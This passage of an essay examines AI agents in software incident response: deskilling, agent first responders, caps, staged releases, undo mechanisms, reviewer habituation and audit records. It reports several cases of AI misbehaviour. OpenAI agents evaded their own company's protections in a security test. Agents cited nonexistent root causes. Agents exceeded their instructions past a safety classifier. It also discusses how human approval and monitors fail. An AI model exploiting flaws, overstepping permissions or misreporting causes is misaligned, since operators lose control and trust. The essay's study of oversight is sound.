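Language models have weakened part of his argument. A model can quickly read 200,000 lines of code and every old incident ticket, so finding out what a program does now takes much less work. The reason for a rule is harder to recover if it was never recorded in a file, as with the phone call about the ninety seconds. And when an agent writes a rule, perhaps no person ever knew the reason.

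*Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode with OneUptime founder Nawaz Dhandala, reports that the company's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. To keep up, each would have to read about 4,500 lines every working day. By Naur's definition, most of that code was never alive, because no programmer has had a theory of it. Naur thought only people could have such a theory, but the abilities he listed were explaining, justifying and changing a program. If an agent can do all three reliably, the company has lost less than his definition suggests, though it then depends on the agent to understand its code as well as to repair it.

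### Predicting a system from outside the loop

People who control a system directly keep a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An on-call engineer called at three in the morning doesn't have that time to prepare.

Psychologists describe someone who only watches or approves as *out of the loop*. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They compared five levels of control, from no help to full automation, and then made the expert system fail.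 People with low situation awareness took longer to decide on their own after the failure. Participants using automation had still noticed the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. The researchers concluded that this was most likely because participants had switched from actively working things out to passively watching.

This result probably carries over to a single shift, because an engineer who has approved an agent's proposals all evening is in a similar position when the agent gets stuck. It is weak evidence about what happens over several years, because the participants lost track of a task they had just been given rather than forgetting a system they had once known well.

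Kaber and Endsley tested ten divisions of labour between person and computer on 30 students playing a computer game. Boxes moved towards the centre of the screen, and the students had to choose which to eliminate before the boxes got there. They eliminated the most boxes when the computer only carried out their choices, and fewer when it also helped to think of strategies, apparently because considering its suggestions was extra work. An engineer who decides the order of restarts and lets software carry them out is using the better of these two arrangements. But the game left no time for investigation, which makes up much of incident work.

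Single experiments like these are small, and they disagree. A meta-analysis of 18 of them found a trade-off that researchers call the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and calculated the correlation with people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
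|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently results rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much. Most participants were students.

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose what to do. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, although only two of the experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. If this holds for incidents, authority levels are a poor guide to how much understanding people will lose. An L1 tool that recommends a restart has already chosen the action, even though it isn't permitted to carry it out, while an L2 agent that only reports its evidence leaves the choice to the engineer.

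Researchers dispute whether the effect exists in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study was not a proper test. An experienced on-call engineer is more like a nuclear operator than a student playing a game, so the effect could well be weaker in operations than the averages suggest. But nuclear operators train regularly for failures, unlike many on-call engineers.

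### Losing practice

Bainbridge argued that people who stop using a skill get slower and clumsier at it, and that people who never practise it don't acquire it, because this sort of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If she was right, a company could automate its repairs and see no harm for years, until its experienced engineers left.

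A study of doctors offers some evidence of the first kind of loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on screen during bowel examinations. They compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

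That is a large drop for experts in a few months, but nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, so hurry or tiredness could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that these doctors used several times a day. Spotting an odd line on a dashboard is somewhat similar, but finding out why four servers ran out of memory takes reasoning about a particular system, and that skill may fade faster or more slowly.

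The evidence for the second kind of loss is better and comes from software. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know, half of them with an AI assistant (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

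How the engineers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it for explanations did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions. The trial lasted about an hour and tested programming rather than live incidents. Still, debugging unfamiliar code is a good part of what a new on-call engineer does, and I expect this result to carry over better than the one from the clinics.

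Engineers have usually got their practice from routine incidents. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that AI will shorten the average incident while complex ones take much longer, because the people who have to solve them will be out of practice. The average can hide this. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each. If agents cut the routine ones to five minutes but the hard ones now take eight hours, the average still falls from about 41 minutes to 29. Kalache offers a forecast rather than data, and he works for Rootly, which sells incident software and helped to develop an incident simulator. A company could test the forecast by reporting routine and hard incidents separately.

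### How often people still have to step in

Nash found that 75 percent of 189 incidents needed people to resolve them, which suggests that hard incidents still need people fairly often. She drew the reports from the VOID, a database of public incident reports that she runs. For each incident, she recorded details such as whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped solve it.

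Public reports leave out most repairs that worked, which inflates the share of incidents that people had to resolve, and some of her search terms inflate it further. "Retry storm" describes automation that is already doing harm, and "alert" could bring in incidents where the software was only meant to raise an alarm. If a company's software handled 10,000 faults in a year, 40 of them led to public reports, and people had to resolve 30 of those, the share would be 75 percent of the reported faults but 0.3 percent of all faults. The study does show that when an incident gets bad enough to report, an engineer will probably have to understand it.

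### A backlog of unexplained repairs

Suppose the shop has grown into a large company. Its repair loop makes 30 repairs a week that have no known cause, and its engineers have time to investigate 12. After 26 weeks, the other 18 a week add up to 468 repairs that remain unexplained.

This need not mean 468 unknown faults, since one leak could account for a hundred restarts. A team can therefore learn a good deal without clearing the backlog, provided it chooses the 12 at random. Each repair then has a 40 percent chance of investigation and a 60 percent chance of being passed over. If a fault causes four repairs in different weeks, the chance that the team investigates at least one is

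1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

Investigations sometimes fail, however. If only half of them find the cause, each repair has a 20 percent chance of leading to an explanation:

| Repairs the fault causes | Chance of at least one investigation | Chance of finding the cause if half of investigations succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% |
| 8 | 98% | 83% |

For this to work, the team has to choose repairs at random. If it takes each week's repairs in order, it will run out of time around Wednesday and never look at a fault in the weekend backup. Picking whatever looks interesting will lead it to keep skipping dull repairs such as the nightly restart.

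Grouping repairs by symptom lets the engineers cover more of them in the same time. If the 30 repairs fall into nine groups, each with the same component and symptom, the engineers can investigate one repair from each group and still have time for three more. But one symptom can have several causes. If nine of ten restarts for full memory come from an old leak and the tenth from a new one, investigating one restart has only a 10 percent chance of finding the new leak, and the team may then consider all ten explained. The three remaining investigations are best used on second examples from the largest groups.

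Neither method is much help in catching a fault that occurs once. Random sampling misses 60 percent of these, and some, such as a repair that deleted customers' orders, will matter more than any leak. The team could reserve four of its 12 investigations for repairs that touched customers' data or that the loop had never made before, and draw the other eight at random from the remaining 26. The chance of catching the fault that causes four repairs would then fall from 87 to about 77 percent, which seems acceptable.

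An AI agent with read-only access could investigate all 30. The company would then have 30 explanations a week but time to check only 12, so 18 would go unchecked.

### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should answer every alert first. In his essay *On-Call is Now Theatre*, quoted at length by Hochstein (2026) in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, he wants software that investigates incidents by itself, makes the repairs it can and calls a person only for "something genuinely novel". The engineer would then start with the evidence already assembled. Dhandala told DevOps Paradox that he would put an agent on call today, though he would not have done so six months earlier. He would still have a person review and merge the fix.

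Lorin Hochstein, who conjectured in 2017 that reliable systems fail mostly because of their own safeguards and repairs, expects many teams' agents to do well at automated repair. He worries about incidents in which an agent calls no one, tries a repair that makes things worse, and then tries another, so that people join only after several failures. They have to understand a fault that was too hard for the agent, along with everything the agent has done since, and they may have to counteract its changes while it keeps making them.

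His reasoning starts from Ashby's law in control theory, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the situations it has to handle. Only a very complex controller can deal with every kind of incident, and people find complex controllers hard to predict. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a colleague's. His example is the OpenAI agents that used unknown security flaws to get past the company's own protections. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so they are weak evidence of how often a repair agent would do this, but they show that capable agents can pursue a goal in ways their owners did not foresee.

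Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when an incident is beyond its ability. Tane's plan depends on this, and the test results so far are not reassuring. On ORCA-bench, agents named nonexistent causes in up to 40 percent of cases, and an agent with a plausible but wrong cause has no reason to page anyone. A simpler trigger, which wouldn't rely on the agent's judgement, could page a person whenever a repair fails its recovery check. This would catch much of what Hochstein fears, but not repairs that pass the check for the wrong reason.

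Tane's argument is stronger on total downtime. In the example with 95 routine and five hard incidents, downtime falls from 67.5 hours a year to about 48, even though the hard incidents take twice as long. But an eight-hour outage can cost a company far more than sixteen half-hour ones, and there may be no written procedure for it, as AWS's engineers found in October 2025.

### Whether agents can teach what they know

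Engineers also lost knowledge when they made every repair themselves. Someone who fixes a server at four in the morning may write only "restarted, fine now" in the ticket. An agent can write a full account every time. Anthropic describes a file where Claude records what happened, the root cause, the fix and anything worth remembering after each resolved incident in the company's build and test system. Claude reads the file before each new investigation. An engineer there also worked through one incident with Claude step by step, then had it turn the experience into a 617-line guide to that class of bug.

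Such records could restore much of the knowledge that a fault exists and why a rule is there, as long as their explanations are right. They are probably more complete than what most tired engineers would write, but Anthropic does not compare the two or test whether people who read the file get better at handling incidents. The engineer behind the 617-line guide understood the bugs because he had investigated them, but a colleague who lets Claude follow the guide may never need to investigate them.

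Kalache, who co-founded a software school where students learned by repairing broken systems, thinks that agents' explanations are useful but cannot replace practice, just as watching Serena Williams doesn't teach anyone to play tennis. Bainbridge thought the same of classroom teaching without exercises. In the Anthropic trial, engineers who asked for explanations while doing the work themselves learned more than those who delegated it, which suggests that explanations can help when combined with practice.

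Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. A company could likewise give its engineers one routine incident in ten, with the agent ready to take over after a set time. In the same example, engineers would handle nine or ten incidents a year, and each would last about 25 minutes longer, adding four hours of downtime. The loss of practice added 20 hours a year on the hard incidents, so the arrangement would reduce total downtime if it prevented more than a fifth of that.

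Ten incidents a year is little practice for a team of eight, however, so the engineers would need simulated incidents too. Airline captains in the United States have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, which includes engine failures that most will never experience in flight. Rootly and its partner Uptime Labs offer a similar exercise, in which a trainee investigates an outage at an imaginary online shop while language models play an impatient chief executive and customer support.

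No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, using faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. An engineer at the shop could practise on a test system, with the agent switched off and a different hidden fault each time, to learn to tell a leak from a shortage of servers.

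## Limits on what a repair loop may do alone

The shop's repair loop will sometimes act before any of its engineers knows what is wrong, however well they are trained. The company can still decide in advance how much damage a wrong repair may do. It can cap the size of a repair, test its effect, undo it or hold it for a person to review. Each of these limits slows down some correct repairs, and each can fail in its own way.

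### Caps and thresholds

A *velocity cap* limits how much a loop may change or remove in a given time. Kubernetes has one for machines that stop reporting. By default, it waits five minutes, then evicts the machine's programs by removing them and starting them elsewhere. According to Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?*, it normally clears one machine every ten seconds, but only one every 100 seconds when many are down at once. Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* warns that faster evictions can overload the cluster, and that programs that don't fit elsewhere delay the recovery.

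The cap delays recovery when the machines really are broken. If a fire destroys 30 machines in a large cluster, clearing them takes five minutes at the normal rate and 50 at the slower one. A cap on speed also doesn't limit the total, since one machine every ten seconds is still 360 an hour. A cap on one loop also doesn't limit what several loops do together. The cap AWS planned after its October 2025 outage applies to each load balancer separately, so a hundred load balancers with the same faulty health data could all stay within it and still remove too much capacity.

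A *healing threshold* stops the repair loop when too many machines look broken, because a mistaken diagnosis is then more likely than so many separate breakdowns. Azure's threshold worked this way in 2012. Kubernetes stops evictions in an unhealthy zone if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer and slows them if it has more, according to Huawei Cloud's *Large Cluster Threshold*.

Load balancers have a similar safeguard. When too few servers pass their health checks, an AWS load balancer "fails open", meaning it ignores the checks and sends traffic to every server. By default this happens only when no healthy server is left, which would be far too late for the shop. Its customers send 850 requests a second and each of its ten servers can answer 100, so it needs nine servers and should set the threshold at nine. But if the checks are right and two servers are broken, failing open sends a fifth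 of the requests to servers that can't answer them. Removing those two would leave the shop only 6 percent short of capacity, though retries could then make the overload worse.

A threshold also stops healing when a real disaster breaks many machines at once. For the loss of a whole group of data centres, AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers* therefore recommends "static stability" over mass replacement. This means paying all year to keep enough spare servers running to survive the loss without starting new ones.

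### Releasing a repair in stages

A staged release tries a change on a small share of machines before the rest receive it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, extended this practice to most of its configuration changes after two global outages in late 2025. Its new tool, Snapstone, packages a change, releases it gradually, and rolls it back if monitoring shows that the network's health is declining. In the system that runs customers' own programs, free customers get each change first.

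The first stage has to include the machines on which the repair could go wrong. Microsoft's email fix failed only under heavy load on servers with many processor cores, so a week of running it on smaller machines would not have revealed the fault. Each stage also has to last long enough for a fault to appear. This is a problem for urgent security fixes, because customers in the last stage stay exposed until the fix reaches them.

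Even a correct test can mislead if it is too short. During the first of Cloudflare's two outages, on November 18, 2025, a database query produced a new configuration file every five minutes. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query, so the network would recover for a while and then fail again. If good and bad files had been equally likely, the chance of three good ones in a row would have been one in eight, and any repair made just before them would have passed a fifteen-minute recovery test. A repair loop should therefore keep testing for several times the length of any regular cycle in the system, and delay its next repair until the test ends.

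### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS, one of the two agents in Zhao and colleagues' audit that act alone, tests every repair and undoes the ones that make matters worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call this property *Transactional No-Regression*. It depends on a single number for how bad the system's state s is:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of missed service targets, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

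The agent groups its commands into a *transaction*. It records the system's state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, the agent keeps the changes. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state. No transaction can therefore end with a higher severity than it began with. If the severity was 15 when the agent detected the failure, it will be at most 15 after every transaction, however many repairs the agent tries.

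The proof needs three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** A lock lets only one of STRATUS's agents change the system at once, and the agents that detect and diagnose failures can only read. The lock doesn't bind engineers or other repair loops, so an undo could wipe out a change that an engineer made in the meantime.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly. It keeps a stack of the changes and reverses the latest first. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot reverse, or replaces it with one it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.
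- **Bounded risk.** A transaction may contain at most 20 commands. This limits how long the lock is held up by one repair, but not the damage, since a single command can shut down every server.

The guarantee also does not cover severity during a transaction. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent shuts a program down, installs a bad version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents see only the severity of 15 before and after the transaction, but customers are using the system while severity is at 30.

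The number the agent uses to judge its changes also doesn't capture every kind of harm. Deleting a year of old orders might not set off an alert, cause a missed service target or break a machine, so the agent would keep the change. It would also count switching off an alert as an improvement.

Using the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark and 9 of 18 on ITBench. The next best agent on AIOpsLab solved 6. Chen and colleagues removed parts of STRATUS to find out why it did better. When it could try only one repair, it solved 2 of the 13 problems. When it could retry but not undo failed repairs, it solved 3. Failed repairs evidently left the system under repair in a state where later attempts seldom succeeded.

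That is good evidence for undo, although 13 problems are few. The ITBench score is weaker evidence, because in eight of its problems the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the failing containers. The software that injected the fault no longer recognised the containers after the restart, whereas a real misconfiguration would have survived it. Undoing and retrying also takes time. STRATUS needed about 13 and a half minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the next best agent.

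### Actions that cannot be undone

Undo works best on settings and software versions. If the shop restored its whole database to an earlier state, it would lose every order customers had placed since. Other actions, such as charging a card or sending an email, affect things outside the system.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. A payment is compensatable because the shop can refund it, but the refund won't reverse an overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. The benchmark concentrates on a common accident called a *lost acknowledgement*, in which the agent asks another service to do something, the service does it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks just like a failure.

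The researchers ran 2,880 pairs of trials, with one trial in each pair run normally and the other with a lost acknowledgement. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. Of the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7 percent. Agents that just tried again repeated the action, such as charging a customer twice, in 53.3 percent of trials. These were small models that run on a single computer, but the researchers found a similar gap with commercial models.

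The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore the repeat. In the two payment tasks that supported keys, recovery rose to 100 percent, from 40 percent in one and 65 percent in the other. But over all tasks, duplicates fell only to 45.4 percent, because most of the services ignored the keys. Improving the agent won't solve this, so the shop has to find out which suppliers recognise repeats and forbid the agent to retry with the others until it has checked what happened to the first request.

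A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If the shop holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, a loop that has mistakenly queued messages to 40,000 customers can still cancel them before they go out. The drawback is that every password reset will also arrive ten minutes late.

### Stopping a loop during an outage

A stop control is a last resort for repairs that get past the other limits. Engineers seldom use it, so its faults can stay hidden for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), a fault in its stop control caused an outage on December 5, 2025. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the company's firewall inspect larger requests, to protect customers against a newly published vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch" meant for misbehaving firewall rules.

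The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then crashed when it looked for results that the rule had not produced. The command had reached every server within seconds. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

A stop control has to be fast, which rules out most of the staging that would have exposed this bug. The alternative is to test it beforehand on every kind of action it may have to stop, including a repair already under way. If the shop stops its loop just after the loop has taken server three out of use, the server stays out of use unless the control also finishes or reverses that step.

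Engineers must also be able to reach the control. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a global outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to end it, and only a handful of people had emergency access. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff had practised using it in a drill on April 7. The shop would make the same mistake if it put the stop button on a web page that runs on the same servers as the checkout.

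### When to act before diagnosis

Some repairs are too urgent to wait for a person but too risky to always automate. *AOI* (2025), which describes AI agents for operations, notes that acting too early can be unsafe and acting too late prolongs the outage. A short calculation can settle many of these cases.

Let q be the chance that the proposed repair is right, c the cost of the outage per minute, d the number of minutes a person needs to decide, and H the harm that a wrong repair would do. If the repair is right, acting at once saves d minutes of outage, worth cd. If it is wrong, acting at once does harm H, which a person would have prevented. The outage itself lasts about as long either way, because someone still has to find the right repair. Acting therefore pays on average if

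qcd > (1 − q)H

or, rearranged, if H is less than cd × q / (1 − q). Suppose an outage costs $5,000 a minute and a person takes 20 minutes, so that waiting costs $100,000. With q at 90 percent, acting pays only while H is below $900,000. A restart easily meets that condition, but deleting a database probably doesn't.

The limit depends heavily on q:

| Chance that the repair is right | Acting pays if a wrong repair costs less than |
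|---|---|
| 99% | $9,900,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 |
| 60% | $150,000 |
| 2 in 13 | $18,000 |

The last row gives the success rate of STRATUS's first repair in the test without retries. Being able to undo a repair makes it reasonable to act even on such poor odds, because it reduces H to a few more minutes of outage.

Overestimating q, the probability that a repair is right, can turn an expected gain into a loss. If a right repair would gain $100,000 and a wrong one would cost $500,000, acting gains $40,000 on average when q is 90 percent but loses $140,000 when q is 60 percent. A company should therefore estimate q from its record of similar repairs, not from the agent's own confidence. A short record is weak evidence, since repairs that are right only 86 percent of the time still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The record also has to count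 correct diagnoses, because a rollback that happens to empty the memory looks like a success even if the diagnosis was wrong.

The rule also fails when one fault hits many machines and the loop applies the rule to each machine separately. Suppose 200 servers show the same symptom, each server's outage costs $25 a minute, and a wrong restart does $2,000 of harm. With q at 90 percent, the expected gain per server is $450 and the expected loss is $200, so the loop restarts all 200. If its mistakes were independent, about 20 restarts would be wrong and the other servers would keep the shop running. But the servers share one diagnosis, so there is a 10 percent chance that all 200 restarts are wrong. If that would close the shop and cost $4 million, the expected loss is $400,000 against an expected gain of $90,000, so the loop should wait.

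A trial on one server can change the answer. Suppose a right repair always cures the first server, and a wrong one appears to cure it one time in five. After a success, q rises from 90 to about 98 percent and the limit on H rises from $900,000 to $4.5 million, so the loop can go ahead with the rest. This calculation ignores the few minutes the trial took. If a wrong repair would always look successful at first, the trial adds no information, so q stays at 90 percent.

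### How carefully people approve

Waiting for a person to review a repair makes sense only if that person would catch a wrong one. If reviewers catch a share r of wrong repairs, waiting prevents only that share of the harm, and the condition for acting becomes qcd > r(1 − q)H. Recent evidence suggests that r can be very low.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with its coding agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate model that judges each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

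With r at 13.6 percent, the $900,000 limit becomes $6.6 million. A $5 million mistake then falls under the limit because a tired reviewer would let most such mistakes through anyway. The mistake is no more acceptable than before, so the company should forbid the action or improve the review.

The testers weren't working on their own systems and had less to lose than an on-call engineer. Anthropic was also arguing for the feature that replaces human approval. The company's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but most requests are probably safe, so careful reviewers would approve most of them too.

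Approval also seems to get easier with habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit better than well-founded trust.

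Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An engineer who gets the same restart request at three every morning is both familiar with the request and short of time. This is a further reason to doubt Microsoft's advice to let an agent act alone wherever people have consistently approved its proposals.

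### What improves review

Many approval requests leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

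Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better information helps. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

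| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain, since the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. With the best display, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe, a far higher share than an engineer would normally see. But the 17 extra seconds matter little in an outage where a decision takes 20 minutes. At the shop, "Restart server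 three?" could become "Restart server three, which will empty 42 customers' baskets. The last restart was nine hours ago."

Reviewing whole plans may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents but only 3 percent of single commands. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, though they haven't tested either. A company could also measure r for its own engineers by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally slipping in a harmless request that looks dangerous.

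### Removing approval from low-risk actions

The simplest way to make people review actions more carefully is to ask them less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone could reverse them and how much damage they could do. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The shop could forbid its loop from deleting orders or changing its own limits, let it take one server out of use, and require approval for refunds or for restarting several servers.

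Suppose an engineer gets 100 requests a day, four of them dangerous, and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session. That is one every five days. If software approves the 90 requests that look safest, the engineer may catch 17 percent of the dangerous ones that remain. Even if the software approves one of the four by mistake, the engineer would then catch about one every two days. Most dangerous requests would still get through, so the caps and the undo remain necessary.

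Running a program in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can damage only what is inside, can remove many approval requests without any judgement about individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving whatever happens inside a sandbox reduced requests by 84 percent. A sandbox is less useful for a repair loop, which has to change the live system.

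Software can also assess the riskier actions, but it makes different mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary commands, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and call a person. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

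Sorting actions by risk requires judgement. When reviewers rated 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), they agreed only moderately on which were risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A list of safe actions also covers actions one at a time, whereas the invoices reached the auditor through a series of permitted steps.

The shop's restart is low-risk on any one night, and an engineer asked to approve it every time would just learn to approve it without checking. But the shop can limit the loop to one automatic restart per server per day. In December, when the memory fills in fifteen hours, the second restart would need approval, and an engineer would learn from the request that something had changed.

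## Records from which a repair can be reconstructed

When the shop's loop requests a second restart in December, the request may go to an engineer who joined a month earlier. To judge the request, she has to reconstruct the loop's earlier repairs. An *audit record* is a record that lets someone reconstruct a repair they weren't there for.

Most software keeps an activity log, which holds much less. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of software designs for AI agents, calls for a trail that records what an agent did and why. Yet its sample code stores little more than the time, the session, the name of the action, whether the action was starting or had failed, and any error message. At the shop, such a log would contain a line like "04:13:30, session 8841, restart server three, starting".

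### One restart in full

Suppose the loop restarted server three early on November 10, when traffic was normal and memory took thirty hours to fill. An audit record of that restart could look like this:

| What the record holds | Entry for this restart | What the log line leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and its time | At 04:12:00, memory on server three was at 85%. It had climbed from 10% over 25 hours without falling, while the server handled 100,000 visitors | Why the loop acted, and how old its readings were |
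| Operating rules in force | Version 14: restart a server above 85%, at most once a day | Whether the loop would do the same today |
| Diagnosis | None. Nobody knows why memory grows | Whether anyone understood the problem |
| Alternatives rejected | Rollback: no release for nine days. Extra server: traffic was normal | Whether another repair was available |
| Exact action | Stop new visitors at 04:12:10, wait for payments to finish, restart the program at 04:13:30, return visitors at 04:13:50 | What happened to customers who were paying |
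| Identity | The account "repair-loop", which can restart this program and redirect its visitors | Whether the loop, an agent or a person gave the command |
| Authority | The head of operations approved version 14 on August 3. Nobody approved this restart individually | Who is answerable for it |
| Result | At 04:15, payments worked and memory was at 10%. At 16:15, memory was at 46%, the same as twelve hours after the previous restart | Whether the repair worked, and for how long |
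| How to undo it | Impossible, because the restart emptied 18 baskets. If the program had not started again, the other three servers could have taken its visitors | What the restart cost |

The second reading under "Result" shows that memory is filling up again as before. If the record had ended at 04:15, the repair would have looked completely successful.

The evidence also supports much of a diagnosis. Memory use rose by 75 percentage points while 100,000 visitors came, or 0.75 points per thousand visitors. If other records show the same ratio on busy and quiet days, each visitor probably leaves something behind in memory. An engineer could then predict, weeks before December, that doubled traffic would fill a server's memory in fifteen hours, even without knowing about the abandoned baskets.

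She can only do this if the record contains the readings themselves. A link to a dashboard may be useless after a few weeks, because monitoring systems often replace old readings with averages. Twenty-five hours of memory readings at ten-second intervals are only 9,000 numbers, so copying them into the record takes very little storage.

When evidence was gathered can matter as much as what it showed. In the AWS outage of October 2025, an Enactor checked that its plan was the newest but applied it long afterwards, when it was no longer the newest. An entry reading "check passed" would have been true, but a reader would have needed the times of the check and of each change to see the problem.

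Published lists of fields cover most of the table. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a list with the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it read, the operation and the outcome of any policy check. It adds that software should write each entry when the event happens, since an account written at the end can leave out whatever no longer seems relevant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Neither list includes the version of the operating rules or a way to undo the action. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a bad repair came from a rule that is still in force.

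If a person approves a repair, the record should also include what that person saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are inadequate where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log entry reading "Approved at 18:04" is little evidence of oversight if the engineer saw only "Restart server three?" and answered in two seconds.

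### Making changes to the log visible

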